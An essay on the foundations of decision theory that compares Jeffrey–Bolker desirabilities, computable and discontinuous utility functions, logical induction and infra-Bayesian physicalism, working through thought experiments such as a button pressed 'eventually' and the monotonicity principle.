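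This answers the objection, and it does not require worlds. The standard account of the second kind of supposition, which Lewis proposed, does use them, moving the probability of each world to the nearest world in which the supposition is true. Joyce also writes some of his formulas as sums over the atoms of an algebra. But in a book published the year before, Joyce (1999) proved a theorem like Bolker's in which probability and preference under a supposition are the basic notions, and he presented it as a foundation for both theories. An agent can therefore be a causal decision theorist without assigning utilities to worlds, but she needs beliefs about what her acts would cause. Jeffrey had hoped to reduce these beliefs to ordinary conditional probabilities, but Joyce doubts that this is possible.

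### Where do the events and their desirabilities come from?

In her review of *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Vanessa Kosoy agreed that the problem of ontology is real but thought the Jeffrey–Bolker framework offered only a hint of a solution. A complete solution would have to specify the language in which the agent describes events, explain how observations change their desirabilities, and include proofs that such an agent behaves well. Demski hoped to meet these demands with logical induction, a theory of how to reason about mathematical facts one has not yet proved, but Kosoy did not think he had shown that this would work.

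The framework does have a rule for ordinary learning. When an agent learns that E is true, the new desirability of any event A is the old desirability of "A and E". Before the letter arrives, Anna gives her friend's recovery a desirability of 9. If the news is good, that desirability rises to 10, which she already gave to his recovering and her receiving good news.

The rule works only if E was already in the algebra. Suppose Greta reads about an amoeba that lives in warm water and infects swimmers. She had never thought of such a thing, and she now believes there is a 0.1 chance of meeting it on a warm swim. If that swim still has a desirability of 10, the axioms require only that

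0.9 × des(warm swim without amoeba) + 0.1 × des(warm swim with amoeba) = 10

Values of 10 and 10 satisfy this equation, and so do 12 and −8. She might also decide that the swim is no longer worth 10. The axioms rule out incoherent combinations but do not determine which coherent one she should adopt.

An ontological crisis is a more serious version of the same problem. When Edith stops believing in her ghost, austerity removes the ghost's moods from her algebra, but the axioms don't determine how much she should care about the pipes. Dora can describe tomorrow's events in terms of her old body or her memories, and she could satisfy every axiom whichever person she decided to care about.

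The framework still has an advantage over reductive utility in milder cases. If Greta learns that water is made of molecules, she can keep "the water is warm" in her algebra, with its desirability unchanged, and add the molecules as further detail. A reductive utility function would need a new detector for warm water. Kosoy objects that the framework does not explain how Greta's old events relate to her new ones. The axioms would allow her to believe that the molecules had nothing to do with the warmth.

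## Must an agent be able to compute the value of a whole world?

Greta could value her swim without specifying a complete world. A utility function over worlds seems to require more, because its input is a whole world, and no embedded agent can hold a whole world in mind. Greta's brain is part of her world. If her brain can be in a trillion states, and a lamp in another country can be on or off whatever state her brain is in, there are at least two trillion possible worlds, so she cannot have a separate mental state for each.

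If the value of a world depends mainly on a small part of it, an agent could approximate that value by examining only that part. The claim that utility is computable, one of the three tenets of reductive utility, implies that a finite part is always enough for this.

### Why a computable utility function is continuous

Suppose a machine computes a utility function U in the sense of *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*. We give it a world ω, written as an infinite string of bits, and a margin of error ε, and it stops and outputs the number q. It has had time to read only finitely many bits, say the first k. If ω′ is another world that begins with the same k bits, the machine will do exactly the same thing and output q again. Both utilities must therefore be within ε of q:

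|U(ω) − U(ω′)| ≤ |U(ω) − q| + |q − U(ω′)| ≤ 2ε

So U is continuous, which means that for any world w and any margin, there is a number k such that every world sharing w's first k bits has a utility within that margin of U(w). For example, suppose bit n records whether the sun shines on day n, counting from day 0, and sunshine on that day adds 1/2ⁿ⁺¹ to a world's utility. The first ten bits then determine the utility to within 1/1024, because all the later days together can add at most that much.

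Demski's example of a preference that is not continuous involves a button. Suppose Helen gets 10 if she ever presses it, no matter how long she waits, and −10 if she never does. Each day's bit records whether she presses it. If a machine could calculate her utility to within 1, it would eventually stop on the string 000…, in which she never presses, and output a number between −11 and −9. If it had read k bits by then, it would output the same number for a world in which she waits k days and then presses. But that world is worth 10, so no such machine exists.

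One reader of the essay thought Demski had chosen a bad way of describing worlds. The reader argued that if all that matters is whether Helen ever presses the button, we need only two worlds, "pressed" and "never pressed", and anyone can compute a function of those. Demski replied that an agent is likely to build its picture of the world around what it can perceive. Helen can see whether she has pressed the button today, but she can't see on any day that she will never press it.

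We could try to have both by putting an extra bit before the daily record, which is 1 if she ever presses the button. Her utility would then depend only on that first bit. But as Demski points out, a 1 followed by endless zeros would describe no possible world, since it would mean that she presses the button eventually but not on any day. He challenged another reader to find a way of describing worlds that makes the utility computable, covers every world and ensures that every string describes a possible world.

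This challenge is impossible to meet if a machine must also be able to determine the day on which Helen presses. A machine that stops on every infinite string has some fixed limit on how many bits it reads, because otherwise we could construct, bit by bit, a string on which it never stops. It could therefore return only finitely many different days, but there are infinitely many days on which Helen might press.

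The difficulty depends on the future having no end. If the button stopped working after a thousand days, a machine could read a thousand bits and give the answer. One discussion of the essay suggested a weaker requirement, that the machine produce a series of guesses that eventually becomes correct. A machine could guess −10 until it finds a press and then switch to 10 for good. It would be wrong for only a finite time in any world, but in the world where Helen never presses, it could never establish that its guess was final.

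### Updating an expectation

People routinely pursue goals they can't fully evaluate. A reader gave the example of a general who can't calculate his chance of winning a war but can tell that some actions would increase it. Demski answered that such judgements must have some basis. A program that learns to play Go can learn to estimate which positions are promising, but only because it can score finished games. If the general is like the program, perhaps he too needs to be able to evaluate a completed world.

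Helen's world is never complete, but she can still have an expectation about it and revise it each day. Suppose she begins with a probability of 1/2 that she will never press the button, and a probability of 1/2ⁿ⁺² that she will first press it on day n. The chances for the individual days are 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, which add up to the other 1/2. After n days without a press, the days that remain have a total probability of 1/2ⁿ⁺¹, so the chance that she will ever press is

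(1/2ⁿ⁺¹) / (1/2ⁿ⁺¹ + 1/2) = 1 / (2ⁿ + 1)

If we call this chance p, the value of her prospects is 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10.

| Days without a press | Chance that she ever presses | Value of her prospects | Value if she lets today pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0 | −3.33 |
| 1 | 1/3 | −3.33 | −6 |
| 2 | 1/5 | −6 | −7.78 |
| 3 | 1/9 | −7.78 | −8.82 |

These values satisfy the averaging rule of the Jeffrey–Bolker framework. At the beginning, for instance, there is a 1/4 chance that Helen presses today, which is worth 10, and a 3/4 chance that she lets the day pass, which is worth −3.33. The average is 0, the value in the first row. Pressing is worth 10 on any day and waiting is always worth less, so she should press at once.

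To calculate each row, Helen needs only her initial probability of never pressing and the probabilities of the days that have passed. She doesn't have to examine an infinite string. Her expectations are still averages of a utility function over worlds, which gives 10 to every string that contains a 1 and −10 to the string that doesn't. The example shows that an agent can use a utility function that no machine can compute, so it is not an argument against defining utility over worlds.

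### When a program presses the button

Helen's calculation was easy because she started with a probability for "never". Vanessa Kosoy, in her review of *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, asks how often an agent with an uncomputable utility function can compute the expectations it needs, and describes a case in which it can't.

Suppose a machine controls the button. At the beginning of time, it chooses a computer program at random by tossing a fair coin for each bit. It then runs the program and presses the button on day n if the program halts after n steps. Helen still gets 10 if the machine ever presses the button and −10 if it never does.

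She can calculate the probability of a first press on any given day. In n steps, the machine can read at most n of the random bits, so she can try all 2ⁿ possibilities and count how many make it halt at exactly step n. In this sense, the probability distribution over worlds is computable. But the probability that there will *ever* be a press is the probability that a random program halts, which is known as Chaitin's constant. No machine can compute it to arbitrary accuracy.

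Anyone who could compute the total probability of halting could solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved no machine can do. A program of n bits has a probability of 1/2ⁿ. If we knew the total accurately enough, we could run every program side by side until the combined probability of those that had halted was less than 1/2ⁿ below the total. Any program of n bits or fewer that was still running would never halt, because its probability would push the sum above the total.

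Helen can find lower bounds by running programs for longer. If the programs that have halted have a total probability of 0.6, her prospects are worth at least 20 × 0.6 − 10 = 2. But she has no general method for finding out how much higher the true value is.

This cannot happen if her utility function is computable. For any margin of error, there is some k such that the first k bits of any world determine its utility to within that margin. She can list the 2ᵏ possible beginnings, work out an approximate utility for each, and average them, weighted by probability. (With a hundred bits this would take longer than the age of the universe, so a computable expectation may still be useless in practice.) Kosoy's example therefore shows that an agent with discontinuous preferences loses the guarantee that computable probabilities give computable expectations.

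### Giving up countable additivity

A remark Demski made to another reader suggests an answer. The problem arises because the probability of an eventual press has to equal the sum of the probabilities for day 0, day 1, day 2 and so on without end. Countable additivity requires this, while finite additivity requires it only for a finite number of events. Demski thinks an agent need not obey countable additivity, because it can adjust only finitely many of its beliefs, which is not enough to enforce a rule about infinitely many.

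Savage did not make countable additivity one of his postulates, and Bruno de Finetti, one of the founders of the view that probabilities are degrees of belief, rejected it. *Beyond finite additivity* (Howson, 2024) explains de Finetti's objection that countable additivity wrongly forbids us to treat all the tickets in an infinite lottery as equally likely. Suppose there is one ticket for each whole number. The tickets can't all have the same probability above zero, because enough of them would add up to more than 1. But if each has a probability of zero, countable additivity implies that the probability that some ticket wins is also zero, although one is certain to win.

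Howson also notes that there is a Dutch book argument for countable additivity. A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent regards as fair but that together guarantee it a loss. Someone who gives each lottery ticket a probability of zero should be willing to promise, for nothing, to pay $1 if ticket 1 wins, and to make the same promise about every other ticket. She will then lose $1 whichever ticket wins. But a bookmaker has to make infinitely many bets with her to exploit her, and nobody can do that one at a time. Demski could therefore reply that the argument demands too much of a finite agent.

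If Helen gives up countable additivity, she can choose a computable probability for an eventual press, as long as it is no lower than the total probability of a press within any finite number of days. Suppose the true chance that a random program halts is 0.6, and she has proved that programs with a total probability of 0.1 never halt. She may then give an eventual press a probability of 0.9, which makes her prospects worth 8. She can update this number each day.

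But she will now be too optimistic. After a long time without a press, nearly all the programs that will ever halt have already halted, so a press is extremely unlikely. Yet her probability of a press will have fallen only to about (0.9 − 0.6) / (1 − 0.6) = 0.75, and she will still value her prospects at 5. The extra 0.3 is not assigned to any particular day, so no number of days without a press can remove it.

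The continuity condition in Bolker's version of the framework rules this out. As the days go by, the event "no press so far" shrinks towards "no press ever", which Helen values at −10. If she thinks anything would be even worse, the condition requires the value of "no press so far" to fall towards −10, but the value she gives it never falls below 5. Demski's remark is therefore true only of a Jeffrey–Bolker framework with weaker axioms than Bolker's.

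### Logical induction

Without countable additivity, we need some other account of which expectations are reasonable. Demski prefers to base his view on logical induction, which deals with uncertainty about unproved mathematical statements.

Ordinary probability theory has no room for this kind of uncertainty. If A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. This follows from the axioms of arithmetic, so anyone who is certain of the axioms ought to be certain of the digit, even if she has never calculated it. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, replace this standard with one that a limited reasoner can meet. It treats the reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market:

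1. Each sentence has a share that is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise. A price of 70 cents represents a probability of 0.7.
2. Each day, a slow process of deduction adds some proved sentences to a list, and the reasoner announces new prices.
3. Traders buy and sell shares at these prices. A trader is a strategy that a computer can work out reasonably quickly, in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days.
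4. We value a trader's holdings in every world that is consistent with what has been proved so far. The trader exploits the market if these values have a lower limit but no upper limit, so that it can make unlimited gains while risking only a limited loss.

A reasoner is a logical inductor if no such trader exploits its prices. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stayed at 50 cents forever. A trader could buy one share a day, and once the sentence was proved, each new share would bring a guaranteed profit of 50 cents. The trader could lose only what it spent before the proof, but its gains would have no limit, so a logical inductor cannot keep that price.

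Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer program can meet this standard, and that its prices settle over time on values that obey the laws of probability. If a quick method generates a series of true statements that take longer and longer to prove, a logical inductor will learn to give each new one a high probability at once, long before it finds a proof. But the program is far too slow to use, and most of the results give no useful indication of how long the learning takes.

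The prices also provide expectations for quantities that nobody has calculated. Suppose a quantity lies between 0 and 1, and the prices of "it is above 0", "it is above 1/4", "it is above 1/2" and "it is above 3/4" are 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2. Their average, 0.55, is a rough expectation, and we can improve it with finer divisions. Demski proposes treating utility as a quantity of this kind. An agent would have expectations about its utility, including expectations conditional on its actions, instead of a utility function to consult. It could revise those expectations in any way that traders could not easily exploit.

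In such a market, traders could buy shares in utility itself. Demski suggests that the shares might pay out gradually, as rewards arrive, but that they could also have a price even if they never paid anything, as collectors' items do. The market would still push the agent to keep its expectations consistent with one another.

### Waiting for ever

A logical inductor handles Helen's original button. If p is the probability that she will press later, waiting is worth 20p − 10 and pressing now is worth 10, so she will press now if she has any doubt. But Demski warns that when waiting has a benefit, such an agent might put off pressing forever.

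For example, suppose there is a light beside the button that comes on when a certain program halts. Pressing the button is worth 10 if the light is on and 5 if it is off, and never pressing is still worth −10. The program will never halt, but Helen cannot prove this from the axioms she relies on. She assigns a probability of 0.9 to the program halting eventually, and she plans to press the button when it does. Waiting for the light is then worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8, which is better than pressing now for 5. If her probability stays above 0.75, she will keep waiting every day and end up with −10.

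Traders cannot correct Helen's prices. A trader that expects the program never to halt can sell shares in "it will halt" at 90 cents each. But the deductive process never rules out a halt, and in the worlds where the program halts later, the trader loses 10 cents on every share. If it sells a share every day, its possible losses are unlimited, and if it stops selling, its possible gains are limited, so it doesn't count as exploiting her prices in either case.

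The growing record of days without a halt doesn't have to change Helen's mind either. Garrabrant and colleagues show that a logical inductor learns not to expect such a program to halt within a very long time, but it can still expect the program to halt eventually. Their result also means that Helen sees little point in waiting a fixed period, such as a hundred days, and then pressing if the light is still off.

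Demski compares Helen's belief that the light will come on one day to a belief in nonstandard numbers. If the axioms of arithmetic cannot prove that the program runs for ever, there is a consistent interpretation of them in which it halts after a number of steps larger than 0, 1, 2 and every other ordinary number. Helen's belief is false, but it contradicts nothing she can prove. She would also have little reason to distrust her optimism, since logical inductors strongly trust their own reasoning, according to *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017).

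There is no general way to ensure that enough dark days would eventually convince her. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that no method of assigning probabilities can be computable, become coherent in the limit, and grow certain of every true statement of the form "for every n, …" as it checks more cases. Logical induction lacks the third property. Helen's first calculation did make her increasingly sure that she would never press, but it relied on a simple list of probabilities whose infinite sum she knew in advance.

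Demski accepts that reasoning about such questions is inevitably fallible. He does not think Helen is incoherent if she has examined her own decision-making as well as she can and still expects to press. He adds that people who built a machine that behaved this way might object strongly, and he hopes to find ways for them to correct it. In the discussion of the essay, he suggests that a person watching the machine might decide it has waited long enough and tell it to press.

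### Are discontinuous preferences worth the trouble?

Kosoy doubts that we need a theory of such preferences. In the discussion with Demski, she called discontinuous utility functions strange and poorly motivated. She also pointed out that they may leave an agent with no best option. Suppose never pressing the button is worth −10 and pressing it on day n is worth 10 − 1/2ⁿ, which is 9 on day 0, 9.5 on day 1 and 9.75 on day 2. Whatever day Helen chooses, the next would have been better, but if she always waits, she never presses it and gets −10. A continuous utility function on infinite strings of bits always reaches its maximum in some world.

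In such cases, Demski would try to limit how much an agent loses through its mistakes rather than ask for a best option. Logical induction does this for beliefs, though he admits that it is harder for utility. He allows discontinuous preferences mainly because he wants the theory to cover every coherent preference, so that it does not exclude some human preferences from the start. He also suspects that we may never finish reconciling different ways of seeing the world, in which case our values might never settle into a function we could compute. He hoped the broader theory would make it easier to prove that agents learn well, but said he had done nothing yet to test this.

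Kosoy replied in her review that it is often better to understand the simplest interesting case thoroughly before generalising, and that nobody yet understands agents with computable utility functions that well. This is good advice about the order in which to do research, but it does not show that discontinuous preferences are irrational, and some of them seem ordinary. A man might want his wrongly convicted grandfather's name to be cleared one day, however long it takes. No finite stretch of history without a pardon shows that his wish has failed. Someone else might want humanity never to die out, which cannot be confirmed by any finite period of survival.

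An agent can want something without being able to compute whether it happens in a given world. One reader objected that a person's utility function has to reflect judgements her brain can make, and no brain can think uncomputable thoughts. But Helen can easily judge that pressing the button eventually is worth 10 and never pressing it is worth −10, and her brain has to store only two events and two numbers to do so. No machine can take the record of an arbitrary world and determine which of the two events is true of it, but Helen's judgement doesn't depend on that ability.

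A defender of continuous utility could try replacing Helen's preference with a similar one with a deadline. Suppose she gets 10 if she presses the button before day 20 and −10 otherwise. This utility function is computable. Under her original probabilities, the chance of a first press on or after day 20 is 1/2²¹, so the deadline changes her expected utility by only about 0.00001. A later deadline would make the difference smaller.

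At the outset, then, she seems to lose nothing by adopting the deadline. But if day 20 arrives and she has not pressed the button, the deadline leaves her no reason to press it, even though she would still have everything to gain under her original preference.

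## Can utility functions be kept by changing what they are functions of?

Helen's simple judgement about the button became a problem only when a machine had to apply it to a complete record of the world. A defender of utility functions could similarly argue that many of reductive utility's problems come from the function's inputs, and that a function with better inputs would avoid them. Demski accepted part of this. In the discussion of *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, he agreed that his essay had not made a good case against utility functions as such. It had argued only that one view that includes them may be less useful than a rival.

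### Utility over the agent's own models

The reader who thought Helen needed only two worlds, "pressed" and "never pressed", was arguing more generally that people evaluate models of the world, not arrangements of quarks, and that they decide what goes into those models.

In one version of this proposal, the input to the utility function is a complete set of beliefs. Let p be any probability function that the agent might have. If Helen cares only about whether she ever presses the button, her utility function is

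U(p) = p(Helen presses the button at some time)

To evaluate an act, an agent works out what she would believe if she knew she was going to perform it, and applies her utility function U to those beliefs. The reader thought this created no new problems, because an agent's beliefs already cover everything she cares about and fit inside her head.

An agent like this need not deceive itself, because it applies U to its present beliefs about what an act would bring about, not to the beliefs it would have afterwards. Anna would therefore still reject Pill B.

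But the proposal differs less from Jeffrey's theory than it seems to. If U is an average weighted by p, as it is for Helen, the utility of an act is just its desirability. If U is not an average, the agent breaks the averaging rule. Suppose Anna's utility were the square of the probability that her friend has recovered. A probability of 1/2 would then have a utility of 0.25. But if she were about to learn the truth, her expected utility would be 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, so she would pay money to hear the news even if she could do nothing with it. People do have such wishes, but this one is about her own beliefs and not about her friend.

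Demski's main reply was that an agent can always add another fact to its models, and that an atomless algebra represents this openness. In his view, even "and there is nothing else" is another proposition the agent can add. The reader answered that the utility function doesn't have to depend on the new facts. Helen can learn as much as she likes about the button's wiring, and her utility function will still depend only on whether she presses it.

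That is a good answer for Helen, because she knows how any new fact bears on "pressed" and "never pressed". Edith's two inputs were "content" and "restless", and when she learned about the pipes, she could not tell which applied. So a short list of inputs also needs a way to connect those inputs to whatever the agent later learns.

### A familiar ontology with finer detail underneath

Vanessa Kosoy's first answer to Demski supplies such a connection. She proposed that utility should depend on the world as described in whatever ontology the agent's values use, which she called "macroscopic". Microscopic physics is then a more detailed account of how the macroscopic world changes.

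Suppose Iris skates on a pond. Her utility is 10 on days when the pond has ice and 0 on days when it has only water. She later learns that ice can be thick or thin and that water can be cold or mild.

| Fine state | Coarse state | Utility today | Chance of ice tomorrow | Expected utility tomorrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thick ice | ice | 10 | 0.9 | 9 |
| Thin ice | ice | 10 | 0.3 | 3 |
| Cold water | water | 0 | 0.2 | 2 |
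| Mild water | water | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every fine state s belongs to a coarse state c(s), and its utility is U(c(s)). Thick and thin ice are equally good today, but Iris now has a reason to thicken the ice, because that improves her chances tomorrow. Her new knowledge changes her plans but not her utility function. If she later learns about molecules, each row will divide into a vast number of molecular states, all belonging to the same coarse state as before.

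De Blanc's agent adopts a new theory and then searches for a map back to the old one. Iris never needs to search, because she considers only theories that come with a map. This prevents an ontological crisis, but it also limits what she can learn. If Edith's coarse ontology has only the states "content" and "restless", every theory she can consider will contain a ghost that is either content or restless. She can discover that there is no ghost only if "no ghost" was among her coarse states from the beginning.

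Before Iris knows about thickness, she may be unable to assign a single probability to ice tomorrow. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty. Kosoy represents it with a set of probability distributions, and the agent judges each option by its worst expected utility across the set. By this rule, if Iris thinks only that the chance of ice is between 0.3 and 0.9, her prospects for tomorrow are worth 3.

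Demski worried that this would make an agent far too cautious. He suggested that people who reasoned this way with everyday physics would fear that any experiment creating unusual conditions might destroy the world. Kosoy replied that the agent is not completely uncertain about the fine detail, because it has probabilities for different refinements of its coarse beliefs. For instance, if Iris thinks thick and thin ice are equally likely, her prospects are worth 6.

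His other objection was about values that do not belong to any one ontology. In the ontology of classical economics, as he sketched it, only individuals have utility, they value only their own pleasure, and adding one person's utility to another's requires an exchange rate. In what he called the "hippie" ontology, people and things have good or bad energy, and two people can be on the same wavelength. Someone who found value in both could not combine them by giving each a probability, as Iris does with thick and thin ice, because they are not rival accounts of the same things. Demski thought reconciling them would take philosophical work, and he saw no reason to assume that the work would ever end. He also mentioned beauty that nobody observes, since it is unclear which objects in an ontology would have it.

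Kosoy answered that Demski was mixing the question of what preferences an ideal agent can have with the question of what preferences humans have. She thought her framework gave at least a good first approximation for the first question. Human preferences are only partly coherent and change over time, and she saw no reason why a mathematical theory of rationality should predict that economists and hippies will be reconciled. On beauty, she could understand someone who valued wild nature, or who wanted certain computations to have results with some mathematical property, but could not make sense of anything more abstract.

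I think her distinction is right, but it narrows the defence. The defence then shows only that an agent that begins with a settled coarse ontology can keep its utility function while its physics improves. It doesn't help someone who is still deciding which ontology her values belong to, as Dora is before she goes to the clinic.

### Beliefs about physics and about programs

Kosoy herself later pointed out another drawback of the map from fine states to coarse ones. Kosoy and Alexander Appel's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2021) considers an agent that prefers simple hypotheses and values paperclips. Each of its hypotheses already has to include a rule for finding paperclips among the particles, so adding a law such as "if all the paperclips are red, a constant of physics doubles" takes very few extra words. The agent would take this absurd law seriously, although a physicist who had to describe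 paperclips from scratch would find it extremely complicated.

Kosoy and Appel therefore look for an input to the utility function that does not depend on any particular theory of physics. They choose facts about which computations the physical world carries out.

Their theory builds on infra-Bayesianism, the general theory of agents that use sets of probability distributions. In AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy explains that infra-Bayesianism is meant to analyse learning when the true environment may not be among the agent's hypotheses. An embedded agent is always in this situation because it cannot hold a whole world in mind. A set of distributions lets it state the regularities it has found and leave the rest unspecified.

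A physicalist hypothesis has these parts:

- **Computational universes.** A computational universe, γ, is a list that gives an output for every program under consideration. Most such lists contain mistakes. In one of them, 7 × 9 is 42.
- **Physical states.** A physical state, φ, describes the physical world. One hypothesis may use atoms and another quantum fields.
- **Joint beliefs.** The hypothesis itself is a set of probability distributions over pairs (γ, φ). (The formal definition also lets the probabilities add up to less than 1.)

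The beliefs have to be joint because physical things can carry information about mathematics. If someone types "7 × 9" into a working calculator, what appears on the screen depends on the answer.

An operation called the bridge transform uses these joint beliefs to determine which programs a world runs. It adds to each pair the set α of all computational universes that the physical facts leave open. If every member of α gives a program the same output, the world runs that program. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (Marcus Ogren, 2025) illustrates this with 7 × 9. If α contains one computational universe where the answer is 16 and another where it is 42, nothing in the physical world can depend on the answer. In such a world, nobody has ever worked it out in their head or arranged 63 objects in a 7 by 9 grid.

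In the simplest cases, the bridge transform allows the triple (γ, α, φ) if it meets two conditions:

1. γ is a member of α.
2. If we replace γ with any other member of α, we get a pair that the original hypothesis also allows.

Suppose there is one program, whose output is 0 or 1, and one lamp. The agent does not know the output.

| Hypothesis | Pairs it allows | Possible values of α when the lamp is on |
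|---|---|---|
| The lamp shows the output | (0, off), (1, on) | {1} |
| The lamp is always on | (0, on), (1, on) | {0, 1}, {0} or {1} |

Under the hypothesis that the lamp shows the output, α cannot be {0, 1}, because replacing 1 with 0 would give the pair (0, on), which the hypothesis excludes. So the world runs the program. If the lamp is always on, α can be {0, 1}, so the world might not run the program. But α can also be {0} or {1}, so the world might run it, perhaps in some detail that the agent's physics leaves out.

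Some cases fall in between. Suppose the lamp comes on with probability 0.9 if the output is 1 and 0.2 if it is 0. The world then runs the program with probability at least 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7.

Ordinary probabilities would make this trivial. An agent that is certain 2 + 2 = 4 considers no list with a different answer, so α always settles the question and every world counts as running "2 + 2". Kosoy explained in the discussion of *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* that an agent can meaningfully ask whether the universe is running a program only if the agent has Knightian uncertainty about the program's output.

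### Utility over what the world computes

A physicalist agent's utility function takes the pair (γ, α) as input and ignores φ, so its inputs stay the same when the agent switches from a theory of atoms to a theory of fields. Kosoy and Appel also prove that moving to a more detailed physical description can reveal further computations but never gives the agent reason to doubt one that the old description had established.

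To express an ordinary preference this way, the agent needs a theory of the thing it wants, written as a program. Kosoy and Appel consider an agent that wants diamonds, which it could define using a theory of chemistry or quantum mechanics. A history that contains diamonds then counts as real if the world runs the program that simulates that history. The two theories might pick out the same things as diamonds in our universe but different things in another, and Kosoy and Appel regard the choice between them as a matter of definition. They think human values similarly rest on a "theory of people" implicit in our brains.

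This makes the choice of program important. Edith could write one that takes "fire lit" and returns "content", but warm pipes would run such a simple program as well as any ghost. To exclude the pipes, she would need a program detailed enough to be a theory of a ghost's mind.

The theory also seems unable to express a preference for real ice over simulated ice. If Iris values the computation that describes ice on a pond, a computer that simulates the pond in enough detail gives her what she wants. She might object that a simulation of ice is worth nothing to her. She could enlarge the program to include the surrounding countryside and herself on skates, but a larger computer could run that too. Kosoy and Appel accept this as part of their position that value belongs to computations and not to the physical processes that carry them out. Many people would accept that view of minds, but fewer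 would extend it to ice.

### How the agent finds itself

Let G be the agent's program, which takes a history h of actions and observations and returns the next action. A physicalist agent exists in a world, with history h, if the world runs G on h. The agent doesn't need a marker like the one in a centered world, because the bridge transform determines where, if anywhere, G runs.

An agent like AIXI treats its own observations as basic. To use a theory of physics, it has to add a rule that picks out its camera from everything else in the universe. It can easily describe the event "all my pixels go black", so it has to take seriously the possibility that physics will change when this happens. Kosoy and Appel remark that throwing a towel over a camera should not break physics. A physicalist agent gives little credence to the idea that it would, because a camera is a very complicated object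 in physical terms.

A physicalist agent can also ask why it exists. Its program might run once in a world, many times or not at all, and hypotheses under which it is likely to run have more influence on its decisions. It can therefore favour the theory of evolution because the theory explains its existence, whereas AIXI simply assumes that it exists.

Kosoy and Appel propose that a selfish agent should value a world as much as the best history that any copy of the agent experiences there. If a copy's history ends early, the agent assumes the worst continuation.

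This changes the value that self-locating preferences give to W in the example of the women in identical rooms. As exact duplicates, the women are two copies of one program. The best-off copy in W is warm, so W is worth 10, the same as world X, where both are warm. Averaging over the two rooms gave W a value of only 5.

Because the women share a program, they share a utility function, even after they open their doors. The woman in room 2 will not use her switch, since her copy is already warm and the switch would only reduce the best result from 10 to 9. She will sit in the cold and regard herself as well off. Carla's copies agree too. The best-off copy gets 1 if the chooser keeps and 2 if she gives, so Carla wants the chooser to give, both before and after the copying.

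The theory is consistent because it leaves out the preference that caused the problem. Each woman hoped that *she* was in room 1, but no fact about which programs the world runs corresponds to that hope. Kosoy and Appel suggest that people may need an additional theory that predicts which of several copies "I" will experience.

The agent still keeps some of its own point of view when it makes decisions. In updateless decision theory, choosing an output for a history h also means choosing for any copy that has been given false memories of h. Kosoy and Appel instead make an agent responsible for its action after h only if the world really ran the earlier steps of h. They argue that an agent cannot learn unless it trusts its own memory.

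### The monotonicity principle

The example of the lamp that is always on shows the theory's most controversial feature, which is that the bridge transform can establish that a program runs but never that it doesn't. The agent judges its options by the worst case, so if it would be bad for a program to run, the agent assumes that the program may be running no matter which option the agent chooses.

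Suppose a world can contain an experience of joy, an experience of agony, both or neither. The second column below shows an agent's starting utilities, and the last column shows the utilities it will act on. Each utility in the last column is the lowest starting utility among its own row and the rows whose worlds contain more of these experiences.

| What the world certainly runs | Starting utility | Utility the agent acts on |
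|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | −10 |
| Agony only | −10 | −10 |
| Joy only | 10 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

The agent originally preferred an empty world to one that contains only agony. It now acts as if it were indifferent between them, so it would make no effort to prevent the agony. It was also originally indifferent between "both" and "neither", but it now strongly prefers "both".

Kosoy and Appel prove that this happens with any utility function. Whichever one the agent is given, it acts as if its utility function never decreases when the world runs more programs. They therefore require utility functions to have this property from the start, and call the requirement the monotonicity principle. It implies that destroying everything is always the worst outcome, and that adding a separate world can never make things worse. A selfish agent must regard death as the worst thing that can happen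 to it. Nolan's Sadsack, who wants most of all never to have existed, cannot be a physicalist agent of this kind.

*Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity principle* argues that the underlying problem is assuming the worst about whatever has not been observed. In its example, an agent can create a person and torture him for a hundred years, and a child will get an ice cream as a result. Suppose the agent thinks that torturing many exact copies of a person is not much worse than torturing one. If the badness grows with the square root of the number of copies, going from no copies to one adds 1, but going from a million to a million and one adds only 0.0005. An agent that assumes the worst will assume that the insides of quarks already contain countless copies of this man being tortured, so one more makes almost no difference. It does not assume that there are hidden ice creams,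 because those would be good, so the child's ice cream still counts in full and the agent accepts the offer.

A commenter on that post pointed out that the argument also needs the premise that anything might be running out of sight. Infra-Bayesian physicalism includes this premise because it makes hypotheses behave well when the agent moves to a more detailed physics. The commenter conjectured that such behaviour is important for learning but admitted that nobody knows whether it is necessary.

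### Justifying the principle or removing it

Kosoy and Appel were not sure what to make of the principle. They found it most plausible that perfect physicalists must obey it but that people are not perfect physicalists, since evolution had no need to make us so. They also considered accepting the principle's odd consequences. Either way, a theory meant to preserve utility functions still cannot represent a common human preference.

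A subtler suggestion was that an agent can never be certain what death is like, since it has never died. If it gives some probability to an afterlife, it will rank death above the worst possible outcome. We could then reinterpret someone who seems to prefer death to agony as someone who isn't certain that death is the end. This might describe some people, but if Sadsack got his wish, there would be nobody to have an afterlife. And someone who hopes a distant planet contains no life rather than endless misery doesn't expect anything to happen to the creatures who were never born.

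About a year after the original post, Kosoy still called this the strongest objection to the theory, and wrote that every solution she knew required "biting a strange philosophical bullet". Ogren later presented a solution that Kosoy had devised. It replaces the original bridge transform with a "conservative" one that, roughly, keeps only the largest sets α that the hypothesis permits. For the lamp that is always on, this leaves only {0, 1}, so the agent concludes that the world does not run the program. In general, the agent assumes a program is not running unless its hypothesis gives a reason why the program must be.

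The agent can now act on the starting utilities in the table and prefer an empty world to agony. A selfish agent with several copies can also care about more than the best-off one. For example, it could value W at 5 by averaging over the two women, though it still couldn't represent either woman's hope of being in room 1.

Ogren shows that the conservative transform can produce every hypothesis that meets two reasonable conditions, including hypotheses under which certain programs do not run. The conditions are that the true computational universe always belongs to α and that the agent cannot be confident of a program's output unless the world runs the program.

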